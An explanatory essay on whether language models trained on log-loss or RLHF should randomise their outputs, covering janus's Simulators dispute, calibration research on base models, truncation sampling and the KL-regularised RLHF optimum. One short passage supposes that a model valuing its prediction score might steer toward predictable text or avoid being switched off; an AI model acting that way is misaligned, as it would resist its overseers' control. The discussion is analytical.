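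A language model that starts every conversation afresh resembles this driver. Suppose a novelist opens two conversations and asks for a character's name in each. She values the pair at 7 if the names differ, 4 if both are A, and 0 if both are B. If the model gives A with probability *q* and B otherwise, the expected utility is 14*q*(1 − *q*) + 4*q*², which peaks at 4.9 when *q* = 0.7. Always giving A yields only 4. A utility function over *pairs* of outputs can therefore make a 70/30 split the only best choice for a model with no memory between conversations. If the model had access to the first name when choosing the second, it could always pick a different one and achieve a utility of 7.

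Exploration does not give an expected-utility maximiser a reason to randomise. Suppose a gambler has two plays. A familiar machine pays 1 with probability 0.6. A new machine pays 1 either every time or never, and the two are equally likely. Playing the familiar machine twice earns 1.2 on average. Trying the new one first, and switching to the familiar one if it doesn't pay, earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 on average. A gambler who starts with the new machine with probability *p* therefore earns 1.2 + 0.1*p* on average, so it is best to always start with the new machine. The value of information changes which plan is best, but expected utility is still linear in the probability of following each plan.

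Thompson sampling, a popular method for such problems that dates from 1933, does randomise. It chooses each option with a probability equal to that option's chance of being the best, so it would start with the new machine only half the time. This is probability matching applied to the gambler's beliefs. It is useful in larger problems, where the best plan is often too hard to compute.

Finally, people might care about the probabilities themselves. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic Choice Functions Generated from Deterministic Preferences over Lotteries*, considered people whose ranking of lotteries is not linear in the probabilities. Such a person can strictly prefer a mixture to every option in it. Machina later gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright.

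Her preference violates the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected-utility theory, unless we count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome. A developer who ranks models by expected log-loss has a similar preference. In the running example, the developer ranks a 70/30 output distribution above certainty of A and above certainty of B.

janus's sentence about utility maximisers is therefore too general. It holds if utility depends only on each single output and the system's probabilities have no other effects.

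### The log score as a utility function

A more basic objection is that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can produce the forecast that log-loss favours. Suppose the agent chooses a forecast *q* and receives utility ln *q*(*x*) when *x* comes next. Its expected utility is then minus the expected log-loss, so it chooses the true distribution. In the running example, it reports 70/30 every time.

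This agent does not randomise, and the linearity proof applies to it without change. Because expected log-loss is strictly convex, switching between reports of 0.5 and 0.9 would do worse than reporting 0.7 every time. As the agent's uncertainty grows, its forecast spreads out but its behaviour does not become more random, just as a meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain is not behaving randomly. Randomness enters when someone samples an answer from the forecast, and the agent's utility function does not cover that step.

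Statisticians have long treated forecasting as a decision of this kind, as in Bernardo's 1979 paper on the logarithmic score, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. J. L. Kelly had found a similar rule for gambling in 1956. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning and B has a 30% chance. A gambler must divide all her money between them, and the bookmaker doubles the winning stake. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she should put 70% on A and 30% on B. Her wealth then grows by 40% if A wins and shrinks by 40% if B wins, and its logarithm rises by 0.082 on average. If her utility is wealth itself, she should put everything on A, which multiplies her money by 1.4 on average but leaves her with nothing 30% of the time. Both gamblers maximise expected utility without randomising, even though the first divides her money in proportion to the probabilities.

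Log-loss has an equivalent utility function if utility can apply to forecasts. janus's contrast holds only between forecasts and single outputs.

One can reply on janus's behalf that training a network on a score does not make that score its goal. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares also adjusts parameters to lower a loss, and nobody concludes that the line prefers small errors. Zack Davis, who defended janus's post on LessWrong, likewise described gradient descent, the usual training method, as curve fitting.

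Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly warns against confusing levels of description. It argues that an AI is a next-token predictor in the same sense that a person is a next-sensation predictor, and that an AI is also something more in the same senses that a person is. This weakens both the inference that a system trained on prediction cares about prediction and the inference that it has no goals at all.

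If a forecaster could influence the text, it would behave differently depending on whether its score was its goal or had merely shaped it. The best expected log score is −0.611 on the 70/30 prompt and 0 on a prompt with only one possible continuation, so an agent that valued its score would have a reason to steer towards predictable text. janus adds that such an agent might also try to improve itself or avoid being switched off, since both would help it predict well.

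Pretraining on a fixed body of text does not reward any of this, because nothing is sampled from the model and its forecasts cannot change the text or make the next example easier. This argument covers only what training rewards. A network could still acquire goals in some other way, so janus limited the claim to models that have internalised the prediction objective.

### The dispute over *Simulators*

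In a LessWrong review, Habryka wrote that the post's core thesis was wrong and that many people had drawn confident, mistaken conclusions from it. He saw no reason to think log-loss corresponds to a "simulation objective". In his view, a simulator predicts a system by stepping it forward through time. He doubted that GPT-4 answers an arithmetic problem or a hard geography question purely by simulating the mind of the person who wrote the text.

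Habryka traced the main problem to a point Yudkowsky (2023) made in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* about how hard prediction can be. The web probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who writes "8051, 83, 97" only has to multiply 83 by 97, but a model given "8051" has to factor it to predict "83". If the list always puts the smaller prime first, the next number is certain, and the best possible forecast has zero entropy. A model that cannot factor the number has to spread its forecast over several primes, and most of its sampled answers will be wrong.

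Yudkowsky made the same point about human error. Training rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes, which is different from being prone to them. An actress can reproduce someone's mistakes exactly without being prone to them herself. A choice that looks random to one forecaster can also be partly predictable to another. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has read all of a person's social media posts and can give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word that person invents. Its log-loss on that word would be 1.61 nats, compared with 10.8 nats for a forecaster that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 candidates.

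Readers disagreed about how much this argument proves. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that it shows only that the training task is prediction, while the title makes a claim about what the trained models are. Yudkowsky's statement that the task is harder than being a human also drew the objection that a more intelligent person would be better at being a human too, so human ability is not the upper limit of that task either. A defender replied that the argument only needs log-loss to keep falling as a model improves beyond human ability, which the example of the primes shows.

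Both objections are reasonable, but neither affects the claim about randomising. Yudkowsky's argument is about how much ability a model needs to reach the optimum. The optimum is a probability distribution whether the network reaches it by simulating writers or by a very different method.

Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't run a simulation forward internally, and offered "prediction objective" as a replacement term. He argued that this objective is special because it lets developers copy intelligence from data. Another commenter distinguished two readings of "GPT is a simulator" and defended only the first. On the first reading, repeatedly sampling from GPT is a simulation whose state is the text so far. On the second, GPT contains a model of the physical world and runs it forward to predict the next token.

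Habryka answered that the first reading covers almost any system that works step by step. His example was AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and searches through future positions. The commenter replied that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, cannot continue as Carlsen would, because its training favours high-scoring moves.

A chess example shows the useful part of janus's contrast. Suppose that in a certain kind of position Carlsen plays the best move 70% of the time and a slightly worse one 30% of the time. A model that minimises log-loss on his games should assign the worse move a probability of 0.3. Training a program to win gives it no reason to play that move, unless being predictable would make it lose games.

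Habryka also called the prediction objective extremely *myopic*, meaning that it scores each token without regard to what comes later. A commenter objected that the loss on later tokens also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, because the network reuses their results. janus mentions this in a footnote, and Habryka conceded that he had overstated the point. Training therefore rewards a network for preparing information that will help with later forecasts, but not for changing the text.

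janus later wrote that *Simulators* mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things, and that readers who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it. This is partly right. Among the mistaken conclusions that Habryka had seen was the belief that a model trained on human text can't exceed human ability. The post itself says that something able to predict everyone is more formidable than any one person it predicts. But its statement about utility maximisers does need the restriction to single outputs, which janus did not spell out.

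### What a target distribution can specify

janus also claimed that a target distribution can specify incoherent behaviour. Suppose that people in the training text choose tea over coffee 70% of the time, coffee over juice 70% of the time, and juice over tea 70% of the time. A model can match all three proportions, and log-loss rewards it for doing so. No single ranking of the drinks fits even the majority choices, because they run in a circle.

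However, if utility depends on the prompt as well as the drink, tea could be best on the first prompt, coffee on the second and juice on the third. A maximiser would then give the majority answer every time and omit only the 30% minorities. So only the part of janus's claim about proportions holds. Log-loss can make a 70/30 forecast the only optimum, but no utility function over single outputs can do so for a 70/30 mixture of answers, even if the function varies from prompt to prompt.

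Text can have a 70/30 distribution without anyone randomising. If 70% of writers always use the first of two spellings and 30% always use the second, each writer may be maximising their own utility function. As with the newspapers' house styles, the best forecast is still 70/30 when the prompt doesn't reveal who is writing. A model that matched this distribution, sampled at temperature 1, would use the first spelling throughout in about 70% of its answers and the second throughout in the rest.

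## How closely base models match the distribution

According to premise 2, trained models come close to the log-loss optimum. Nobody can check this directly, because the distance from the optimum is the model's loss minus the entropy of human text, which is unknown. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, a perfect forecaster's loss might be 1.9 or 1.2. The translation models that Shao and colleagues fine-tuned were certainly short of the optimum, but they could not measure how far short from their experiment.

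Calibration is easier to check because the test requires only forecasts and outcomes. It is also a weaker property, since a forecaster who reports the base rate on every prompt is calibrated. Calibration tests can therefore show whether a model's forecasts are as spread out as its information warrants, but not how much information the model is missing.

### When a low loss brings calibration

A low loss does not guarantee calibration, as the earlier example with two kinds of prompt showed. But the overconfident forecaster in that example, which gave forecasts of 0.98 and 0.02, could have lowered its loss by 0.084 just by relabelling them. Relabelling would not have lowered the calibrated base-rate forecaster's loss.

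In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues turned this observation into a general condition: a model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss by much. The adjustment may use only the forecast, not the prompt, and must treat similar forecasts similarly. The loss can be any proper one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied this condition to whole answers.

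For yes-or-no outcomes, Pinsker's inequality limits the average gap between a model's forecasts and the observed frequencies. If even the best relabelling of the forecasts would lower the model's loss by only 0.001 nats, that gap is at most about 0.022.

This condition is much easier to meet than premise 2. A small network that can't distinguish most prompts may meet it even if its loss is far above the optimum.

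Training on log-loss plausibly produces networks whose loss can't be lowered much by simple adjustments to their outputs. For example, dividing every logit by 1.2 only requires smaller parameters in the network's last layer, so if that lowered the loss, gradient descent should already have done it. Nakkiran and colleagues treat this as an informal assumption. They cite partial support from a 2024 theorem about adjustments that a small network could carry out. Roughly, if training finds the best network in a somewhat larger family, such adjustments can barely lower the loss further, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds that network.

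### Why image classifiers were overconfident

The condition concerns the loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training data. In image classifiers, the two losses diverged. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2017 that modern networks were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width and two common training techniques affected calibration.

Developers usually train image classifiers with many passes over the same labelled images, and a large network can memorise them. Suppose a network has memorised 1,000 prompts, 700 of which continued with A. It gets the lowest loss on each prompt by giving a probability of 1 to the continuation that actually followed, so more training keeps raising its confidence. If the network then gives A a probability of 0.99 on new prompts, where A still follows only 70% of the time, its average loss is 1.389,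 compared with 0.611 if it had given A a probability of 0.7.

A higher temperature would correct most of this overconfidence. The 2017 paper found that dividing the logits by a single well-chosen number was surprisingly effective on most datasets. These networks therefore failed the condition badly, because a very simple adjustment lowered their loss on new images.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) that developers often pretrain language models with a single pass over the data, so each step uses text the model has not seen. Memorising earlier text does little to lower the loss on the next batch, and unjustified confidence raises it.

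The number of passes is probably not the whole explanation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the newest image classifiers in 2021 were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the standard building block of earlier classifiers. Neither size nor amount of pretraining fully accounted for the improvement, which suggests that architecture matters too.

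### Multiple-choice questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of calibration in base models. The researchers tested four Anthropic models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and each pretrained on 850 billion tokens, on questions from large test collections such as BIG Bench and MMLU. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, so the researchers could read the probability of every answer from the model's next-token prediction without sampling.

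The largest models were well calibrated in this format. Calibration error fell with size in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. The result held even for TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions like the one about lightning, where a model that matched what most people write might be expected to do badly. This may be because a list of lettered options looks like an exam, and the answers printed after exam questions are mostly right.

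Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When they instead asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

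Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested versions of these models that had gone through RLHF. These looked badly miscalibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. At that temperature, a forecast of 89/11 becomes 70/30. RLHF had apparently made the forecasts more extreme but preserved most of their information. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort forecasts in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

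They also examined whether a model can predict its own accuracy. For each of many trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and used log-loss to train an extra output of the network to predict whether the model would answer correctly. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the best prediction was 2/3. The table shows how well this worked for the largest model when the extra output was trained on trivia alone and on all four tasks listed. AUROC is the chance that the prediction is higher for a question the model can usually answer than for one it can't, so guessing gives 0.5. Lower Brier scores are better, and on the scale used here, always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25.

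| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often not on other tasks. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia separated easy questions from hard ones very well, so its poor Brier score probably came largely from miscalibration. On the last-word task, it scored worse than a constant prediction of 0.5. Training with log-loss had calibrated the predictions only for the kind of question used in training. By the same reasoning, a base model's good calibration on exam questions is good evidence about its calibration on prompts that resemble its training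 text, but much weaker evidence about its calibration on unusual ones.

### Further training on labelled tasks

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that pretrained language models "don't learn to become calibrated in training". Confidence rose throughout training whether the predictions were right or wrong. They saw the same pattern while varying six factors, including the number of training examples, the number of training steps and model size. They noted that this partly contradicts the accepted views that larger models are better calibrated and that pretraining improves calibration.

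But "training" here means adapting a pretrained model to a task with labelled examples. Pretraining itself was one of the six factors. This setting is much closer to the image classifiers', since the data is limited and a network can fit it almost perfectly. The steady rise in confidence is what one would expect from memorisation.

Other results for adapted models are mixed. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks, including paraphrase detection. Both were calibrated on examples like those they had been trained on. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were poorly calibrated when answering questions, and that changing the temperature helped. None of these studies measured how well a base model forecasts ordinary text, so they don't count against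 Kadavath and colleagues' result. But they suggest that a model can lose its calibration when developers train it further on a small dataset, even with log-loss.

### From tokens to meanings

Kadavath and colleagues labelled the answer options with letters because a model answering an open question may write "Washington", "George Washington" or a full sentence, which spreads its probability for the right answer over many wordings. Log-loss trains the model's probabilities for wordings, and it isn't obvious that the resulting probabilities for meanings will be calibrated.

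Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. They call a model *semantically calibrated* if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7, and the same holds for every other level of confidence.

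They apply the condition of Błasiok and colleagues to these groups. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. It could lower its loss by 0.023 nats per question by making every wording of its most common answer a little less likely, until their total probability fell to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

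It is harder to say whether training can find the adjustment, because a network produces one token at a time. To make Paris less likely, it may have to change the probability of starting with "It's" or "The", before any city appears. It can do this only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer immediately, but not necessarily when they write out their reasoning first, because the final answer then depends on steps they haven't written yet.

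The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions came from four datasets, two of trivia and factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1.

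Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence, and calibration did not improve with model size or accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration did improve with size, but they used lettered options, which may give small models more trouble than direct answers do.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up far less than 100% of the samples. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions arrive at 18 and the rest scatter over other numbers. If 18 is nearly always right in such cases, the model should give it a probability near 1 rather than 0.6. The network can't make this correction at the start because it can't compute which answer most of its solutions will reach until it has worked through the problem. A majority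 vote makes the correction after the solutions have been sampled.

A separate experiment supports this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a little extra training, teaching each to predict the distribution of its own final answers directly from the question. The models that could learn this easily were also the well-calibrated ones.

They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version instruction-tuned with log-loss were both better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using an objective that is not a proper scoring rule. Instruction tuning therefore need not destroy calibration, even if it did in the labelled-task models of Chen and colleagues.

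These results are good evidence that base models spread their answers correctly when they are uncertain, but much weaker evidence about variety. Each question had one right answer, so a perfect forecaster would give that answer every time. The measure, like ECE, also covers only the most common answer. The experiments did not test whether base models reproduce the proportions in which people name fruits or characters.

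### Too much probability on unlikely tokens

Language models clearly fail to match the distribution of text in that they put too much probability on tokens that make no sense in context. Log-loss encourages this because the loss is infinite if a token occurs after the model gave it zero probability.

Suppose that the network cannot predict one token in 1,000, such as a rare surname or a typing error, and has no information about which of 50,000 tokens it will be. Its loss is lowest if it gives these surprises a total probability of 0.001, divided evenly among the 50,000 tokens. That total is calibrated, but a token drawn at random from the 50,000 almost never fits the sentence the way the writer's rare surname does. The same thing happens with the unseen lunches in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, where most of the probability for unseen true posts ends up on invented ones.

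Hewitt and colleagues describe a language model's forecast as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which they call *smoothing*. This is an idealisation, but they show the effect with a much simpler model that predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. Without smoothing, the model's text was coherent over short stretches. With a uniform distribution mixed in, the text turned into nonsense as soon as one stray word appeared, because the last four words then formed a sequence that had never occurred in the training text. The model had no counts for that sequence, so it drew the next word from the uniform distribution alone.

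On this view, truncated sampling is an attempt to undo the smoothing and recover the tokens that writers might use. Top-p sampling does this imperfectly. After "Donald" at the start of a document, the large version of GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. Top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95 keeps only that token and excludes every other continuation, including some far too probable to result from smoothing.

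Hewitt and colleagues proposed *η-sampling*, which drops a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the forecast. The cutoff is the smaller of a fixed number, such as 0.0009, and a number that shrinks as the entropy of the forecast grows. After "Donald", the cutoff is 0.0009, and several names remain above it. After a word like "The", thousands of tokens are reasonable. If the entropy there is 7 nats, equivalent to about 1,100 equally likely tokens, the cutoff falls to about 0.00003. Human judges found long documents generated with η-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods.

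These examples come from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A better model should have fewer unexpected tokens to allow for and so a smaller tail, but it would risk an infinite loss if it reduced the tail to zero. The evidence on how much later models have improved is indirect and comes from measurements of long texts.

### Drift over long texts

If a model perfectly matched the distribution of human text, its average log-loss on human text would equal its entropy, which is its average log-loss on its own samples. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model *entropy calibrated* when these two numbers are equal. A model's samples tend to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

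*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the entropy of each successive word in texts generated by GPT-2 and by an older type of network. Entropy per word stays roughly constant in human text, but in the generated texts it started near the right level and then rose. The likely cause is the mismatch that teacher forcing creates, since one odd token makes the next forecast flatter and another odd token more likely. The paper also proved that if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, the entropy at step *t* can be off by as much as ε + √(ε*t*). For long texts, quadrupling the length roughly doubles the possible error.

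Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on later base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token still rose as the texts got longer, while log-loss on the human continuations stayed flat or fell slightly.

Larger models drifted less, but the difference was small for ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve in which the error is proportional to the model's size raised to a power. An exponent of zero means size makes no difference, and a more negative exponent means the error falls faster as size increases.

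| Text | Exponent predicted by theory | Older models (Llama 2, Pythia) | Newer models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times larger has 26% less error. At −0.35, it has 55% less.

The predicted exponents come from a toy model in which a text derails whenever the program samples a token that appeared only once in its training data. The chance of sampling such a token falls as the training data grows, at a rate that depends on how heavy the tail of the distribution is. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common token is proportional to 1/*i*^α, the chance is proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the amount of training data. For code, α is about 1.5, so ten times the data cuts the chance by more than half. For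 stories, α is about 1.1, so ten times the data cuts it by only about a fifth, because new rare words keep appearing.

The drift is much better established than this explanation of it. The agreement between theory and measurement is suggestive, but it rests on three datasets, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires an α above 1, but the Wikipedia text has an α of 0.918.

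Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning are two common remedies for excess entropy. Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8, which reduced the entropy but raised log-loss on human text. About the same temperature corrected the entropy in small and large models, which suggests that the unlikely tail, or at least the problem it causes, has not gone away with scale. Instruction-tuned versions of the models also had lower entropy and higher log-loss, and in the largest ones the entropy was too low. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so it does not show how the base models behind the assistants of 2026 behave.

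The temperature result also bears on the condition described by Błasiok and colleagues. Sharpening every next-token forecast by the same amount is a simple adjustment, and it did not lower the base models' loss.

They had left a harder one. Suppose we sharpen the distribution over whole texts instead, by raising the probability of each complete text to a power β and rescaling. The expected log-loss on human text becomes

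β × (original log-loss) + ln Σ *q*(text)^β.

At β = 1, the adjusted model's log-loss changes with β at a rate equal to the original log-loss minus the model's entropy. A model whose entropy exceeds its log-loss can therefore lower that loss by raising β slightly above 1. Drift proves that the model is not at the optimum. But the adjustment requires a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it, and training has no simple way to learn it.

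Cao and colleagues show that a close approximation is possible in principle. Their procedure makes a candidate token less likely if choosing it would make the rest of the text more uncertain. If one can train accurate predictors of that future uncertainty, the procedure removes the drift without raising log-loss, so long texts can be coherent without being less diverse. However, it would need a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text, which requires far too much computation to be practical.

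## What reward maximisation asks for instead

Unlike pretraining, RLHF scores answers sampled from the language model. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on people's preferences, and it assigns each answer a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the language model to make high-reward answers more probable. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a checking program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

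### The objective and its optimum

Let *r*(*x*) be the reward for answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability the model gives it. The simplest objective is the expected reward, Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*). This is linear in the probabilities, so always giving the highest-reward answer is optimal, as it was for the utility maximiser. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this *distribution collapse* in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text, the optimum would still be to produce the best text every time.

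Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally a copy of the model from before RLHF. If the reference model gives answer *x* the probability *q*₀(*x*), the objective becomes

Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*)/*q*₀(*x*)].

The second sum is the KL divergence from *q* to *q*₀, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. To find the optimum, write *r*(*x*) as β ln exp(*r*(*x*)/β) and combine the logarithms:

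objective = −β Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) / (*q*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β))].

The terms *q*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a distribution. Call their total *Z*, and let *q*\*(*x*) = *q*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*. Then

objective = β ln *Z* − β × (KL divergence from *q* to *q*\*).

The model's probabilities affect only the second term, which by Gibbs' inequality is zero at *q* = *q*\* and negative everywhere else. The single best distribution is therefore *q*\*, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalised.

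Like log-loss, this objective has one optimum, which generally gives some probability to many answers. That optimum is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the reward, whereas the optimum for log-loss is the distribution of real text. The amount of reweighting depends on β, which the developer chooses.

### The 70/30 prompt with a reward

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and the rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. Dividing the optimal probability of B by that of A cancels *Z*:

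*q*\*(B)/*q*\*(A) = (0.3/0.7) × exp(0.1/β).

| β | Optimal probability of A | Optimal probability of B | Chance that two sampled answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.118 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

A reward that mildly favours the rarer answer can make the model's answers more varied. As β falls, diversity rises until the reward offsets the reference model's preference for A, at β = 0.118, and then declines. At β = 0.01 the model gives B almost every time, although B's reward is only 0.1 higher. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing.

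A small β may not stop the model from dropping A, because the penalty has an upper limit. Always answering B gives a KL divergence from the reference model of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, and raises the expected reward by 0.07, from 1.03 to 1.10. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.12, which is more than the gain, but at β = 0.01 it is only 0.012, which is less. Log-loss on examples of A grows without limit as the model's probability of A approaches zero.

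Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 35%, correct answer B 15% and wrong answers 50%, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Because A and B have equal rewards, the exponentials cancel and their ratio stays at 70 to 30 for every β. At β = 0.1, the optimum cuts the wrong answers to less than 0.01% and divides the rest between A and B in that ratio.

### A prior and a posterior

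Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*(*x*)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive and B is certainly inoffensive, the 70/30 prior becomes 0.35 to 0.30, or about 54/46 after normalising.

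On this reading, a developer first decides which posterior the model should have and then approximates it. The developer can do this by training the model or, without training, by sampling from the reference model and discarding the answers that a judge rejects. Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, because maximising reward without the penalty ruins the distribution, while methods that minimise a divergence without maximising a reward work well.

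The Bayesian reading is less reassuring when β is small. Since exp(*r*/β) is exp(*r*) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.01 amounts to counting the same evidence a hundred times. Reward models usually convert a gap in reward into a preference with the logistic function, so if B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's, people are expected to prefer B 52.5% of the time. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of B by 52.5/47.5, or about 1.1, which seems reasonable for so weak a preference. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The result is still a posterior in form, but the update is far too large for that evidence. The evidence is also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. They concede that their account so far gives little guidance on choosing settings.

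The derivation also describes the end point of training run to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain KL distance from the reference model. It cites work by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty led to higher scores from the reward model at a given KL distance, but no higher true reward. The formal result does not cover a model whose training stops early, because its distribution may not be close to *q*\*. The paper takes the practical similarity as a sign that this gap may not matter much, but it could matter for diversity, since two models at the same distance from the reference model can differ in which answers they have dropped.

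### When the optimum is itself narrow

Mode collapse is the concentration of sampled answers on a few outputs when many are acceptable. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that it would often happen even with perfect training, whereas a common explanation is that something goes wrong in training. They informally define a good optimum as one that gives every high-reward answer a high probability, and find that common settings violate this in two ways.

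A weak KL penalty can let probability concentrate on one answer even when another has nearly the same reward. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable as the other if the reference model gave them equal probability. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probabilities, has the same problem when its weight is small.

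This is compatible with the proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps one at the optimum. That probability could be 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for any user to ever see the answer sampled.

In the other case, rewards are equal. If one correct answer is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity. Whether they are right depends on premise 3, the claim that the original spread is worth reproducing. For two names in a story, log-loss training would also keep the ratio at 70 to 30. But a chemist looking for new drug molecules may care most about the correct answers that the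 reference model rarely gives. "Designed to mode collapse" therefore fairly describes a weak penalty with unequal rewards, but when rewards are equal, the optimum's spread over the correct answers is only as narrow as the reference model's.

A developer can't easily fix the first problem by tuning β, because each pair of answers balances at its own value of β and no single value balances them all. In one of their simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, but the lower-reward answer was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts a tie at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13, and the simulated model did switch its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In our example the tie came at 0.118.

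### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The *forward* divergence, from the target to the model, averages over outcomes drawn from the target, while the *reverse* divergence, from the model to the target, averages over the model's own samples. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies pretraining as minimising the forward divergence, with the training text as the target. RLHF with the usual penalty minimises the reverse divergence to *q*\*, as the derivation above shows.

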